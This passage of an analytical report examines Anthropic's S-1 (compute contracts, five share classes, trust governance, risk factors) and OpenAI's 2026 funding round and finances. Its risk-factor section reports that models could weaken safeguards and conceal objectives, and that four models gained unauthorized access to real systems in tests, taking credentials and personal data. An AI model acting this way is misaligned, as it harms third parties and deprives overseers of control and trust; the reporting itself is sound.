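If revenue grows 50% a year, the commitments look affordable. They would take 47% of revenue through 2030, less than the 58% that Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Growth of about 41% a year would keep the share at 58%. Even with 50% growth, the first year would be tight, since that year's $70.7 billion in commitments would take 70% of revenue.

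Both cases assume that revenue is spread evenly across each year, and they leave out money from the share sale and the Broadcom notes, which would postpone some payments. The growth case is too favourable in one respect, because Anthropic would probably need more computing than it has ordered if its revenue reached several times the present level.

According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company based its computing plans on a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning one it expected to beat about nine times out of ten. Anthropic signed most of the contracts after he spoke. Flat revenue would not cover the contracts, so if Anthropic still plans this way, its cautious scenario must now include substantial growth.

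### The risk of having too little

Amodei also described the opposite danger, that customers would go to competitors if Anthropic ran short of capacity. Up to the autumn of 2026, this was the problem Anthropic had. It wrote in the S-1 that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" and acknowledged that it had underestimated its needs. It had also asked cloud providers for more capacity than they were willing to sell.

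Demand for Claude Code and Cowork surprised Anthropic in 2026, and the company scrambled to find computing suppliers, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Anthropic covered the shortage with expensive short-term computing, which contributed to its third-quarter operating loss. Ordering years ahead exposes the company to a fall in demand but avoids those prices.

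Signing a contract doesn't guarantee that the capacity will arrive on time. Some suppliers still have to borrow money to buy chips and build data centers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also need computing capacity for their own AI products and could put those first. Sean points out that Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was running late.

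Late delivery of computing capacity would limit Anthropic's growth, but it could also reduce or delay what the company owes, as the Microsoft contract shows. Anthropic is in more danger if the capacity arrives on schedule but there are too few customers to use it. In October, the company was still counting on that demand. Mowshowitz expected it to need even more computing than it had ordered, and Anthropic planned to pay for its investments from revenue and by raising more money from investors.

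## Who controls Anthropic and what dangers it disclosed

People who buy Anthropic's shares help pay for its computing contracts but get almost no say in running the company. Its seven co-founders control most shareholder votes, and an independent trust chooses a majority of the directors. In its S-1, Anthropic warned buyers that AI could cause a catastrophe and that its dispute with the US government could damage its business.

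### The five share classes

A company can sell a stake in its profits without giving up control by issuing classes of shares with different voting rights. Anthropic describes five classes on the cover of its S-1.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and co-founders | One per share, together at most 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
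| F | Company owned by the co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

Class A is the only class on sale to the public.

The trust picks four of Anthropic's seven directors through Class T (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Anthropic set up the trust to help hold the company to its public purpose, and intends its trustees to have no financial interest in the company. Four trustees were in office in October: the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure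 borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A fifth seat was empty. The trustees influence Anthropic mainly by choosing directors. Under the S-1, they have no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

The trust had not been using its full power over the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported on October 7 that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie under the company charter at the time.

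The single Class F share gives the co-founders far more votes than their ownership stake would. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares equal about 5% of the company, so together they own roughly 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave the group with about 2%. They would still control 50.1% of the general vote, because the Class F share has no economic value to give away and new share issues don't dilute it.

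Class E gives Anthropic's employees votes only on specified protections, but Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust's independence depends partly on employees of the company it oversees.

Class N shares carry the same economic rights as Class A shares and generally convert to Class A when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. They let Amazon and Google profit from Anthropic's growth without voting in a company that is both their customer and their competitor.

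### What public shareholders can decide

Class A holders can vote, but Anthropic told them they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". If every Class A holder supported a proposal and the founders voted their Class F share against it, the proposal would lose 49.9% to 50.1%.

Public votes would count if a majority of the founders couldn't agree on how to use the Class F share, because its votes would then follow the split among Class A holders. A 60–40 result among Class A holders would then also be the overall result.

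The Class F share disappears once the founders' joint company has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Class A holders could then decide general matters, but the trust would still choose most of the board. Class A holders would also have to wait longer to replace the other directors. The board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, with only about a third of the seats up for election each year, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL.

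Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some requirements that protect outside shareholders. It has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors. She is Dario's sister and a fellow co-founder.

Investors often accept weak voting rights. Lichtenberg cites data from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't prove that founder control improves returns, since founders of the most promising companies may be able to demand more control.

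An investor who objected to Anthropic's structure would not gain much control by choosing OpenAI. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI's commercial company, despite owning only 26% of it.

### The duty to balance profit with other interests

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance the financial interests of shareholders, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic describes that public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run.

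Suppose a new model would bring in $2 billion over the next three months, but its developers want to spend that time testing whether it could help someone build a weapon. The directors of an ordinary company would usually defend the delay as good for shareholders in the long run. Anthropic's directors can also defend it as good for the public, even if shareholders never recover the money. But their duty to balance shareholders' interests with the public's doesn't require them to delay.

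It is also unclear who at Anthropic could insist on one. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring executives to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes that decision, but a safety committee within the nonprofit has explicit authority to halt a release. OpenAI accepted the committee's authority in an agreement with California's attorney general.

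Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety, which supports his view.

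### Warnings about catastrophe and loss of control

Risk factors fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, according to Ortutay (2026), *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. SpaceX's filled 38 of more than 250. Anthropic's section has more than four times as many words as Meta's did, according to a chart in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Length is a poor measure of frankness, because companies have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of. Shareholders who lose money can't easily claim that a company hid a danger it had described.

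Unusually, Anthropic warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", because people misuse it or because the systems themselves act harmfully. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that increasingly autonomous models could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

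Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. Anthropic warned that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could therefore weaken the safeguards meant to catch it or introduce flaws into the training of later models. The company added that models had become better at concealing their objectives, and that this might reduce its ability to measure their alignment.

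Anthropic also reported that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, according to Mills, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

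Competition makes these dangers harder to manage. Anthropic's success depends on having some of the best models, and the company acknowledged that these models' abilities could advance faster than its safety measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that extra safety testing could hurt its competitive position.

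### Insurance, liability and politics

Anthropic warned that a catastrophe might cause more damage than any single insurer could cover, and potentially more than "the insurance industry in the aggregate" could. If an AI system caused $200 billion of damage and a court held its developer responsible, $5 billion of insurance would leave the developer owing $195 billion. That is more than all the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held at the end of June. Shareholders could lose their whole investment but generally no more, so victims would go without much of their compensation.

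Legal responsibility for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, is also unclear. If an agent built on Claude deleted a hospital's records, the hospital might blame the company that built the agent, the employee who gave it access, or Anthropic. Insurers would struggle to price a policy without knowing who would have to pay.

Axios reported in October, in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives as part of an ongoing investigation. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models. The agency said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

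Anthropic's safety positions had also brought it into conflict with the federal government. It refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech. In September, a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

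Nolan reports that Anthropic warned the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. Customers might delay purchases, decide not to buy, or demand extra protection in their contracts.

### Whether the warnings were candid

Nolan writes in *Fortune* that the risk factors are perhaps the wildest any company has published before going public, and stresses that Anthropic explicitly named the danger to humanity. Mills calls the filing "unusually candid".

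Mowshowitz thought Anthropic played the danger down "quite a lot" in the same document. Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, he writes, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. He thinks the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. He also objects that Anthropic understated its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

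The writers judge the S-1 by different standards, so their judgments conflict less than they seem to. Nolan and Mills compare it with other companies' filings, and by that standard it is extraordinarily open. Mowshowitz compares it with what he believes about the danger and about Anthropic. Amodei's public estimates support Mowshowitz on the danger. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. A statement that AI "could pose" existential risks is compatible with a far lower probability.

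His complaint about the cost of safety matters more to shareholders. Anthropic warned them that safety testing could make it less competitive, but the warning is too general to show how much revenue the company would give up. The dispute with the Pentagon suggests that it will sometimes accept a large loss. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with taking bold stands at substantial cost, though he still considers its safety culture inadequate. But he takes the S-1 to mean that Anthropic won't slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. Investors could reasonably conclude that Anthropic would turn down particular uses of its models but keep developing more powerful ones.

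### Which risks OpenAI shares

The risks particular to Anthropic include its dispute with the Pentagon, its founders' control, and computing contracts under which one default could trigger others, although OpenAI also has large commitments. Anthropic also listed damage to Amodei's reputation as a risk.

Every frontier developer faces risks from catastrophe, misuse, uninsurable losses and unclear liability for agents. According to Ortutay, Anthropic also warned that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could hurt its business even if its own models had caused no harm. By the same reasoning, an accident at Anthropic could lead to new regulation or lost customers for OpenAI.

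None of the coverage shows that these warnings affected investors in OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) comes closest. It describes how hard it is for public investors to weigh the promise and peril of Anthropic's technology, but doesn't extend the point to OpenAI's private round. The warnings are also unlikely to turn investors away from OpenAI in particular, because Anthropic had spoken publicly about the dangers for years and they count against both companies. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon would, if anything, make OpenAI look like the safer investment.

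## The terms of OpenAI's round from September to December 2026

OpenAI set out in September 2026 to raise about $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. By December 1 it had secured about $11 billion at $1.25 trillion and was still trying to reach a reduced target of $20 billion. OpenAI has not published the terms, and most of the information comes from unnamed people who spoke to the *Financial Times*, *The Wall Street Journal*, Bloomberg, Reuters or CNBC.

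| Date of report | Amount | Valuation | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-September | Not settled | $1.2 trillion or more | The Information and others |
| September 29 | $30 billion or more sought | About $1.4 trillion | Bloomberg |
| October 22 | Up to $30 billion sought | $1.25 trillion | CNBC, Bloomberg |
| October 30 | About $20 billion sought | $1.25 trillion | *Financial Times* |
| November 6 | About $11 billion received | $1.25 trillion | Bloomberg, Reuters |
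| November 12 | $15 billion raised | $1.25 trillion | CNBC |
| December 1 | About $11 billion secured, up to $20 billion sought | $1.25 trillion | *Financial Times* |

### From the first offers to the October deadline

OpenAI turned to private investors after putting off a share listing. It had filed confidentially with the SEC in June, the same month as Anthropic, but in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "an ill-advised moment to go public". Investors approached OpenAI with a proposal that month, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI拟融资至多300亿美元，投前估值1.25万亿美元，阿联酋投资者与Coatue领投* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's reporting.

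OpenAI and investors started about $300 billion apart on the company's valuation. The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* describes early talks at $1.2 trillion or more. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors had offered $1.2 trillion while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. Two investors later confirmed the $1.5 trillion figure, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). By September 29, OpenAI was asking for a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so the widely reported cut in October was probably its second.

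Some investors objected to a valuation of $1.4 trillion too. The *Financial Times*, citing documents it had seen, reported that OpenAI had lowered the figure to $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) cites CNBC's report that on October 22 OpenAI asked investors to sign by the end of the following week. Anthropic published its S-1 four days after that request. CNBC's sources said OpenAI was close to raising up to $30 billion but had not settled the final amount.

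The deadline was Friday, October 30. That day the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut its target to about $20 billion because some investors had reduced their commitments, and that the first close would probably bring in less than that. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had raised less than half of the original $30 billion. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026), an article on the hedge fund site HedgeCo.Net, reports that CNBC confirmed the lower target on October 31 and that OpenAI had secured about $11 billion by then.

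OpenAI lowered its valuation by 11%, which would normally attract more buyers, but about a week later it cut the amount it wanted to raise by a third. Either the interest behind the "up to $30 billion" figure was weaker than it sounded, or investors changed their minds during that week. The report of reduced commitments suggests that at least some did.

### The first close and the longer wait for the rest

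About $11 billion had reached OpenAI's account by Friday, November 6. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首期融资110亿美元到账 估值升至1.25万亿美元* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's report, says one person expected the rest within weeks. Reuters confirmed the amount and the valuation through its own source. The first close raised 37% of the original target and 55% of the reduced one.

A higher figure, $15 billion, appeared six days later in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), which reproduces a social media post attributing it to CNBC. The *Financial Times* report of December 1 still put the amount secured at about $11 billion. Both figures could be right if the larger one included money that investors had promised but not yet paid. But the *Financial Times* report is more recent and draws on six people familiar with the fundraising, so $11 billion is the safer figure.

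According to the same report, OpenAI had given investors more time to commit. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* that the company was struggling to raise the rest. Based on the $11 billion figure, it still needed $9 billion to reach its reduced target.

The December report put OpenAI's IPO in the first half of 2027. Faisal notes that OpenAI had first expected to list in 2026. But in August, before the round began, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had already told staff that it would be a public company in 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) nevertheless presents the date in the December report as a delay.

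### Who invested

The *Financial Times* reported that investors from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) were likely to be the largest backers. They included MGX, which had also invested in Anthropic. CNBC reported that the UAE investors were leading the round with the American investment firm Coatue. OpenAI had also talked to the asset manager BlackRock, but the later lists of participants do not include it.

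Bloomberg's sources named Coatue and the fund manager T. Rowe Price as investors in the first close. Two investors told Reuters that MGX and SoftBank had also taken part. It is less clear whether three venture capital firms, Sequoia Capital, Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz, had paid by then. The *Financial Times* reported in October that they planned to invest, and Bloomberg listed them in November as investors in the round but not specifically in the first close. None of the reports gives any single investor's contribution.

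Most of these firms already owned OpenAI shares. MGX, Coatue, T. Rowe Price, Andreessen Horowitz and SoftBank had joined the March round, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens the door to individual investors* (2026). One financial adviser told the *Financial Times* that there had been "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. Existing shareholders have an extra reason to support the round, because its failure could reduce the value of their shares.

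### What OpenAI offered them

If OpenAI raised the full $20 billion, the new shares would represent about 1.6% of the company, compared with 14% in March. OpenAI presented the round as an "opportunistic" bridge to an IPO, according to CNBC, so investors could expect a chance to sell their shares on the stock market fairly soon. But they would lose money if they sold for less than they had paid. Two investors told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI might have to list at less than $1.25 trillion unless sentiment towards AI improved.

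The agreement with the UAE investors would also give OpenAI an option to lease new computing capacity in the region, Dina reports, citing the *Financial Times*. A week earlier, one person had told CNBC that OpenAI was still negotiating a commercial deal for computing from the UAE. The reports don't say how much capacity the option covers, what the rent would be or who owns the data centers.

If UAE investors own some of that capacity, they could earn rent from OpenAI as well as a return on its shares. For example, an investor that buys $5 billion of shares and later earns $1 billion from leasing data centers to the company can accept a somewhat higher share price than one with nothing to lease. The UAE group's willingness to invest at a $1.25 trillion valuation is therefore weaker evidence of OpenAI's value than the same decision by a firm like T. Rowe Price.

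OpenAI also planned to sell shares to wealthy individuals and family offices, which manage rich families' money. The *Financial Times* reported in October that individuals could buy later at the same $1.25 trillion valuation. 凤凰网 reported that by November 6, OpenAI was working with investment banks on an offer to wealthy and ordinary investors.

Selling later at a fixed price favours the buyers, who can wait to see how AI stocks perform and buy only if the price looks low. The adviser who described the arm twisting said that no wealthy client had yet shown interest. One adviser's clients are a tiny sample, and OpenAI had raised more than $3 billion from individuals in March. Even if it raised that much again, the round would reach only about $14 billion.

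### Whether $1.25 trillion includes the new money

The $1.25 trillion is most likely a pre-money valuation. CNBC reported that it excludes the new money. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026), Bloomberg had also described the earlier $1.4 trillion as excluding new money. Bloomberg then put the reduction at $150 billion, which implies that it measured both valuations the same way.

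The HedgeCo.Net article instead describes the $1.25 trillion valuation as post-money, and attributes it to the *Financial Times*. HedgeCo.Net may have summarized the report incorrectly, or OpenAI may have changed the terms when it reduced the target, although none of the other reports mentions such a change. CNBC's report is better evidence because it came from people familiar with the deal and addressed the question directly.

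The difference is small because the round is small compared with the company. The table assumes that OpenAI raises the full $20 billion.

| | If $1.25 trillion is pre-money | If $1.25 trillion is post-money |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the new money | $1.25 trillion | $1.23 trillion |
| Value after the new money | $1.27 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| Approximate rise in the share price since March | 47% | 44% |

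Friar said publicly in November that the new valuation was almost one and a half times that of the March round, a description that fits both versions.

### Higher than in March, lower than OpenAI wanted

OpenAI's share price rose between the two rounds. The percentage rise is the difference between the old post-money valuation and the new pre-money valuation, as a share of the old one, because both count the shares that existed between the rounds. For example, a company with 10 million shares and a post-money valuation of $100 million has a share price of $10. If its next round values it at $150 million before new money, each share costs $15, a rise of 50%. If it then raises $50 million, its post-money valuation doubles to $200 million, but the share price is still $15.

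OpenAI was valued at $852 billion after the March investment and at $1.25 trillion before new money in the autumn. Its share price therefore rose about 47%, or slightly less if it issued other shares in between, for example to employees. Comparing the two pre-money valuations gives a rise of 71%, which is too high because it counts the $122 billion investors put in during March as growth in value.

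OpenAI lowered the valuation it sought, but nobody who bought in March had to accept a lower valuation. Investors had not agreed to the $1.4 trillion asking price. The final figure was slightly above the $1.2 trillion that investors reportedly offered in September. Measured from OpenAI's $1.5 trillion figure, the company gave up about five-sixths of the original gap between its position and the investors' offer.

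The amount raised fell short by much more than the price did. OpenAI's $11 billion was less than a tenth of the $122 billion that investors committed in March. That comparison makes the autumn round look weaker than it was, because Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank had promised $110 billion of the March total. Axios reports that Microsoft and a large group of new institutional investors supplied the last $7 billion.

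Neither Amazon nor Nvidia appears in the reported lists of autumn investors, so OpenAI was asking financial firms for much more than they had provided in the spring. SoftBank's share of the $11 billion is unknown, so it is unclear whether the other firms invested more than they did in March.

OpenAI was also still collecting money from the earlier round. Nvidia and SoftBank each had a $10 billion instalment due on October 1. Together these equalled the new round's reduced target of $20 billion.

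### How reliable the reports are

Friar's comments are the main on-the-record evidence. She compared the valuation with March's and confirmed that the round was still open. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg in October and again on November 6, and did not immediately respond to Reuters about the lower target. It responded to the *Financial Times* report in December with growth figures.

The evidence for the first close is good. Bloomberg reported that investors had wired the money, and Reuters had its own source for the same amount. The lower valuation is also well supported. The *Financial Times* saw documents, CNBC and Bloomberg had their own sources, and Friar's comparison is consistent with it. CNBC confirmed the *Financial Times* report of the cut in the target, but neither outlet named its sources.

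Many other articles repeat these reports without adding evidence. For example, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) relies on Bloomberg for the first close and suggests Microsoft as a possible investor because it had joined earlier rounds. That is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't show that Microsoft took part in this one.

People who talk to reporters about a negotiation may want to influence it. Sellers benefit if investors believe the round is nearly full, while reports of weak demand can help buyers get a lower price. CNBC's report on October 22 that OpenAI was close to raising up to $30 billion was far too optimistic. In December, the predictions that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion came from investors, who could gain from a lower price if they had not yet bought.

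## The view that OpenAI's own finances put investors off

Investors had reasons to hesitate over OpenAI before Anthropic published its S-1. They could already read that OpenAI had lost tens of billions of dollars in 2025, that it expected to spend $278 billion more than it took in by the end of 2030, and that its annualized revenue was about $20 billion below the figure they had heard in September. OpenAI had also published no accounts they could use to check its numbers. On this view, OpenAI would have struggled to raise $30 billion even if Anthropic had never filed.

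| Date in 2026 | What became public |
|---|---|
| June 15 | OpenAI's loss of about $38.5 billion for 2025 |
| September 18 | Its forecast cash shortfall of $278 billion |
| October 8 | Annualized revenue of about $50 billion, not $70 billion |
| October 26 | Anthropic's S-1 |
| October 30 | The cut in OpenAI's fundraising target |
| November 10 | OpenAI's third-quarter revenue |

Some investors gave these reasons themselves. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) summarizes a December 1 *Financial Times* report in which investors were frustrated by how opaque OpenAI's finances were and concerned about how quickly it was using up cash. They spoke a month after the target fell, so their remarks may partly reflect what they had learned since.

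Zitron (2026) reported the 2025 loss from audited accounts in his newsletter article *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the *Financial Times* verified the documents. The loss exceeded OpenAI's total spending that year, so at least $4.5 billion of it, plus an amount equal to the year's revenue, must have come from something other than running costs. Accounting charges such as fair-value losses are the most likely cause, as they were at Anthropic. The quarterly operating losses are therefore a better guide to the business.

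### The $70 billion that became $50 billion

In late September, Axios and other outlets reported that OpenAI had annualized revenue of $70 billion. On October 8, the *Financial Times* reported that the figure was close to $50 billion at the end of September. The *Financial Times* relied on documents that OpenAI had shared with its financial backers, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*.

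OpenAI's two annualized revenue figures differ because they count sales through partners differently, not because the company lost customers. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that the higher figure was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue by counting those sales in full. Anthropic counts that way, and investors wanted to compare the two companies. OpenAI's own accounts include only its share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with US accounting rules. Accounting professor Francine McKenna told Mills that the choice depends on how a company sees its role in the sale, including who controls the customer relationship and who has to deliver the service.

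Mills gives no other cause for the $20 billion gap, but nobody has published a breakdown. Partner sales can account for all of it only if the partners keep at least 29% of what customers pay. If they kept 20%, customers would have to spend $100 billion a year through them, which is more than the $70 billion total. If they kept 80%, sales of $25 billion would be enough. A high share is plausible for a partner like Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models as part of its own cloud service.

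Annualized revenue of $70 billion implies about $5.8 billion in September alone. OpenAI's later results put revenue for the whole third quarter at about $10 billion, which would leave $4.2 billion for July and August together, a lower monthly rate than in the spring. So the $70 billion can't have been revenue as OpenAI normally counts it. The $50 billion figure implies about $4.2 billion in September, which leaves a believable $5.8 billion for July and August.

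Accounts differ on who produced the inflated number. Cape Fear Advisors, summarizing the *Financial Times*, wrote that investors had grossed up the figure. The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) attributes the $70 billion to OpenAI itself. In Mills's version, which lies between these, OpenAI's revenue was grossed up in information shared with investors because they had shown interest in the comparison.

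Who calculated the revenue figure matters for trust. If investors did, OpenAI did little wrong beyond letting a misleading number circulate. If OpenAI supplied it without a clear explanation, the company was showing investors an enlarged figure while asking them for a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

The correction would have hurt OpenAI either way, because prospective investors had little else to go on. They treated annualized revenue as the clearest signal of demand, Hürriyet Daily News reports. A $1.4 trillion valuation was 20 times the original revenue figure of $70 billion but 28 times the corrected figure of $50 billion. An investor willing to pay 20 times revenue would have valued OpenAI at only $1 trillion after the correction. OpenAI lowered its valuation by 11% in October, but the revenue figure had fallen by 29%, so the new valuation was still 25 times annualized revenue.

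Landymore (2026) recalls in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that some observers took the discrepancy as an admission that AI companies' business models were weaker than their leaders had suggested. On the day of the report, shares in the cloud company CoreWeave fell 8%, Oracle 6% and Nvidia 3%, according to CNBC figures collected by Cape Fear Advisors, which notes that the timing alone doesn't show that the report caused the falls. If it did, shareholders reacted to a change in counting as though customers were buying less.

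The episode had some connection to Anthropic, since the $70 billion figure existed only because investors wanted to compare the companies. But the S-1 came 18 days later and was separate.

### A smaller loss per dollar and a larger loss

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, up almost 50% from $6.7 billion in the second. That was almost three times the revenue of a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, gives a more exact multiple of about 2.6, which implies roughly $3.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

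The adjusted operating loss also rose, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. These figures come from documents seen by *The Wall Street Journal*, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). The loss grew more slowly than revenue, so the adjusted operating margin improved from −150% to −109%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) gives the loss as $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from $1.50.

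The loss shrank as a share of revenue because revenue grew faster than the loss, but the loss itself still increased. Between the two quarters, revenue rose by $3.3 billion and the costs included in the adjusted figure rose by about $4.1 billion, or about $1.24 for each extra dollar of revenue. OpenAI may have spent some of that money on developing models that will earn revenue later, but the loss will keep growing as long as costs rise by more than revenue.

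In December, the *Financial Times* reported a larger operating loss for the quarter, $13.5 billion. The difference is almost certainly share-based pay. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which relays *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that the adjusted loss excluded $2.6 billion of this pay. Adding it back gives exactly $13.5 billion.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
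| Revenue | 10.0 |
| Costs included in the adjusted figure, by subtraction | −20.9 |
| **Adjusted operating loss** | **−10.9** |
| Pay in shares | −2.6 |
| **Operating loss** | **−13.5** |

Neither figure shows how much cash OpenAI used, because a company can record the cost of computing months before or after it pays the bill.

OpenAI presented these results on November 10, so they can't have caused the cut in the fundraising target unless some investors saw them early. In October, the latest quarterly growth rate investors had was the second quarter's 18%, so OpenAI appeared from published figures to be growing more slowly than it was.

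### The forecast shortfall of $278 billion

The $278 billion figure comes from a presentation that OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal. The *Financial Times* obtained it and reported on September 18 that OpenAI expected negative free cash flow of that amount from 2026 to the end of 2030, meaning it would spend that much more on its operations and equipment than they would bring in.

Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, points out that the forecast had improved since May, when OpenAI expected a shortfall of about $305 billion. But its planned spending had risen. In February, the company told investors that it was aiming for about $600 billion of computing by 2030, while the July presentation put computing and infrastructure at about $856 billion. Some of the increase may come from a broader definition, because the February target did not mention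 infrastructure.

OpenAI can spend more on computing and still use less cash by 2030 if other companies pay for the equipment upfront. Suppose a supplier borrows $10 billion to build a data center and OpenAI rents it for ten years. OpenAI avoids the initial $10 billion bill but repays it through the rent, along with interest and the supplier's profit. Stan similarly notes that free cash flow leaves out the financial burden on OpenAI's partners.

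The forecast also depends on very fast growth. OpenAI expected revenue to rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or about 77% a year. *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿* (鲍, 2026) puts total revenue for the five years at about $840 billion. Computing and infrastructure alone would cost slightly more.

鲍 reports that, at the rate OpenAI was spending, the $122 billion from the March round could run out as early as 2028. The reduced target of $20 billion would cover about 7% of the shortfall, so anyone who bought shares in the autumn had to expect OpenAI to ask for more money.

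Investors had worried about OpenAI's finances before the round began. OpenAI said it postponed its IPO because of growing public concern about the risks of AI, but some investors told the *Financial Times* that another reason was doubt about whether the market could reasonably value a company that kept losing money. OpenAI was also cutting prices to win business customers from Anthropic and from developers of cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Lower prices make it harder to reach a profit unless customers use much more or the models become cheaper to run.

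### Whether $1.4 trillion of computing is binding

Reports on OpenAI often mention computing commitments of about $1.4 trillion. The figure comes from Altman, who wrote on social media in November 2025 that OpenAI was looking at commitments of roughly that size over eight years. His total was for a building programme, some of which was not yet covered by final contracts.

By mid-November 2026, AIStockWire had counted $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI contracts, about half of Altman's figure. The total uses the contracts' face value, including upper limits, so it may overstate what OpenAI has to pay. Oracle accounts for about $300 billion and Microsoft for $250 billion. AIStockWire lists $248 billion for Amazon from OpenAI and Anthropic combined, and at least $110 billion of that is Anthropic's, so OpenAI's part is probably about $138 billion.

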